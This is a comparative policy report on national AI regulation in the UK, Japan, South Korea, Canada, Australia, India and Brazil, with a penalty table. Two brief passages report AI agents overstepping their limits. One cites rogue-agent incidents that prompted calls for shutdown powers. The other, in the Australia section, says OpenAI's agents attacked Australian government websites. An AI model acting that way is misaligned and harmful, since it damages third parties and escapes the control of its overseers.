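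Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027 (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). It plans to focus the summit on "human-centered, trustworthy, and inclusive" AI (ANI, *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva*, 2026). The United Nations has started its own series of talks, and people from more than 170 countries attended the first, in July 2026.

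Britain is trying to make safety the main subject again. It chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" that November. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) lists the compact's four subjects: human oversight, transparency and incident reporting, independent evaluation, and beneficial uses of AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China, which will be hard to arrange while President Trump opposes global AI rules.

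### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July but has never introduced a bill to carry it out. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech.

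The institute continued to test for dangerous abilities under its new name. According to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, it has more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating the latest models in October 2026, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But developers take part voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found ten gaps in British law. For example, the government can't demand access to a model, developers don't have to report incidents, and no official has the power to stop a dangerous release. The committee made recommendations on each gap and suggested that Britain may need a combination of approaches, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety.

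The rogue-agent incidents had already increased the pressure on ministers. In September 2026, members of the House of Lords asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*), and Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI law. In October the government said it would "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*). A week later it proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament.

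Accounts of that amendment differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI-related security incidents happen, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Both can be right, because this kind of clause grants a power and leaves its use to later regulations. Smith's concern about that discretion is reasonable, since Parliament can usually only accept or reject such regulations, not amend them.

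Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, and he gave no date for the bill. He also said governments might have to act before the Manchester summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports his warning that AI could outpace human oversight.

On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds gave the BBC a blunter reason for waiting. He said Britain could lose access to AI models if the law required them to be tested before release, and that no country could pass such a law alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that officials also fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons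 business committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds's fear is more plausible for some rules than for others. Companies have delayed products in Europe when they were unsure what the law allowed, and Britain's economy is only about a fifth the size of the EU's. But a requirement to report serious accidents is unlikely to make a developer abandon British customers. Voluntary access isn't secure either. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain" the institute's access, even though Britain had passed no AI law that might have offended them.

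### Japan and South Korea

Japan considered a stricter law before it chose a light one. In early 2024 a team from the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed legal duties for developers of frontier models. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, imposes no such duties. It created a national AI headquarters led by the prime minister, required a national AI plan, and directed businesses to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies responsible, but the act sets no fines.

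Japanese ministries have long influenced companies through advice with no legal force. Companies tend to follow it because they need the ministries' goodwill and dislike bad publicity. It is less clear that this works on foreign developers. In January 2026, Japan's government asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from making sexualized images of real people, and a minister said the company had not yet replied. X restricted the feature around that time, but several other governments were also threatening the company, some with legal penalties.

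South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, to label realistic fakes, and to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and loans. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

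The safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. A model must also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad risk to people's lives, safety or rights. When the law took effect, officials reportedly said that no model yet met all these conditions, although a year earlier Epoch AI had put Grok-3 well above the compute threshold. The conditions about technology and risk therefore matter as much as the compute threshold, and they leave more to officials' judgment.

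The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A developer that neglects its safety duties would normally be ordered to correct the problem first, and could be fined only for disobeying the order. Korean startups still complained that the law's categories were vague, which makes it hard for a firm to decide whether its loan software is "high-impact". Civic groups said the law did little for people harmed by AI.

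### Canada, Australia and India

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, among the first national AI bills, in June 2022. The bill would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but left that term to be defined in later regulations. Business groups called it vague, and civil society groups complained that the government had hardly consulted anyone. The bill lapsed on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament and announced that he would resign.

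Canada's next government appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said he would not revive the bill in its old form and did not want to overemphasize regulation. A voluntary code from 2023 and a small safety institute remained. In February 2026 Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa. The company had banned the account of the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but had not told the police. The case renewed demands for legal duties, mainly about when a company should report a dangerous user.

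In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, human oversight and record keeping, for high-risk uses of AI and all advanced general-purpose models. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, recommended in August 2025 that ministers pause the plan until they had checked whether existing laws left gaps. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the guardrails and decided to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute with about A$30 million in funding.

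A government that relies on existing laws may find that they don't cover new dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Australian government websites in 2026, and the public learned of it from a news report. Australian privacy law requires organizations to report serious leaks of personal data, but it doesn't require AI developers to report that their agents have misbehaved.

India tried a form of licensing for about two weeks. In March 2024 its technology ministry told large platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to the public. Startups and investors protested, and the ministry withdrew the requirement. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" as one of seven principles. They recommend voluntary measures and state that there is no immediate need for an AI law.

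India and Australia have been tougher about harms that people can already see. Since February 2026, India has required platforms to label AI-made images, audio and video, and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. Australian online safety codes that took effect in March 2026 require companies to keep chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or encouraging them to self-harm. These rules leave frontier developers free to decide how to handle catastrophic risks.

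### Brazil and the cross-country comparison

Brazil's Bill 2338 resembles the EU's AI Act more than any of these do. It would ban some uses of AI, put duties on developers and users of high-risk systems, and give people a right to an explanation and human review. It would also regulate general-purpose models and make developers pay for copyrighted training material. The Senate passed it in December 2024 after removing social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list, a change that technology companies had wanted. The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee in 2025, but the committee postponed its vote until 2026. If the chamber changes the text, the bill must return to the Senate.

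The table gives each country's main instrument and the last major step described above.

| Country | Instrument | Legal force | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Direction since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Testing by the AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Agreement with the developer | None | Promised a law in 2024 and postponed it; proposed narrower powers in October 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Statute without enforceable duties on companies | Developing or using AI | None | Considered frontier rules, then chose cooperation |
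| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | Binding | Generative AI, high-impact uses, and certain models above 10^26 operations | 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year | Stricter, with gentle enforcement |
| Canada | Voluntary code (2023) | Voluntary | Signing the code | None | Lighter after its bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Australia | National AI Plan (2025) | Policy that relies on existing laws | Depends on the existing law | Depends on the existing law | Dropped mandatory guardrails; stricter on children's safety |
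| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Voluntary | Developing or using AI | None | Dropped prior permission in 2024; stricter on fakes in 2026 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 | Would be binding | Risk of the use, with extra rules for general-purpose models | R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation | Stricter bill passed the Senate in 2024 |

Whether a country has an AI law is a poor guide to how strict it is. The maximum fine for a developer with $10 billion in worldwide revenue, $200 million of it in Brazil, would vary widely. South Korea could fine it about $20,000, a fiftieth of California's limit for one violation. Brazil's bill would allow a fine of 2% of its Brazilian revenue, or $4 million. Canada's lapsed bill would have allowed 3% of worldwide revenue, or $300 million, for breaking the bill's main requirements.

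### Why did they choose differently?

Domestic industry explains some of the pattern. South Korea has its own AI developers, including Naver and LG, and its threshold of 10^26 operations puts the safety duties mainly on larger foreign rivals. Japan worried more about slow adoption. In a government survey published in 2025, 27% of Japanese people had used generative AI, compared with 69% of Americans and 81% of Chinese. A government that thinks its citizens use too little AI has a reason not to discourage them, although by the trust argument, rules that reassured them would encourage use.

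Legal habits also affect the choice. Brazil already had a privacy law modeled on the GDPR, so a law based on risk and individual rights was a familiar next step. Britain usually leaves new technology to the regulators of particular industries, which works for a medical device but puts nobody in charge of a general-purpose model. Japan relies on official advice to companies, so it could pass an AI law with no penalties and still expect domestic companies to heed it.

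The effect of American trade pressure is harder to measure. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and South Korea promised in a trade statement that November that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. Neither case was about AI safety. Canada's AI bill lapsed two weeks before Trump took office, so his administration can't have caused the lapse, though it may have made a replacement less attractive. Brazil faced a 50% American tariff and an investigation into its digital trade rules in 2025, but Trump's main stated reason was the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

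Dependence on foreign models gives governments reasons both to regulate and not to. The Commons business committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. If such a country regulates, it risks losing access, as Reynolds fears, but if it doesn't, it has to trust companies and governments it can't control. A British shutdown order could stop people in Britain from using a model, but it couldn't stop a company from training one in California. British law would have even less effect on Chinese open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

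Countries could reduce the risk of losing access by acting together. A developer might withdraw from Britain, but it would lose far more revenue by also withdrawing from Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. These countries could agree on common reporting or testing duties for models sold in their markets without waiting for the United States or China, though Vance's warning in Paris suggests that the United States might retaliate.
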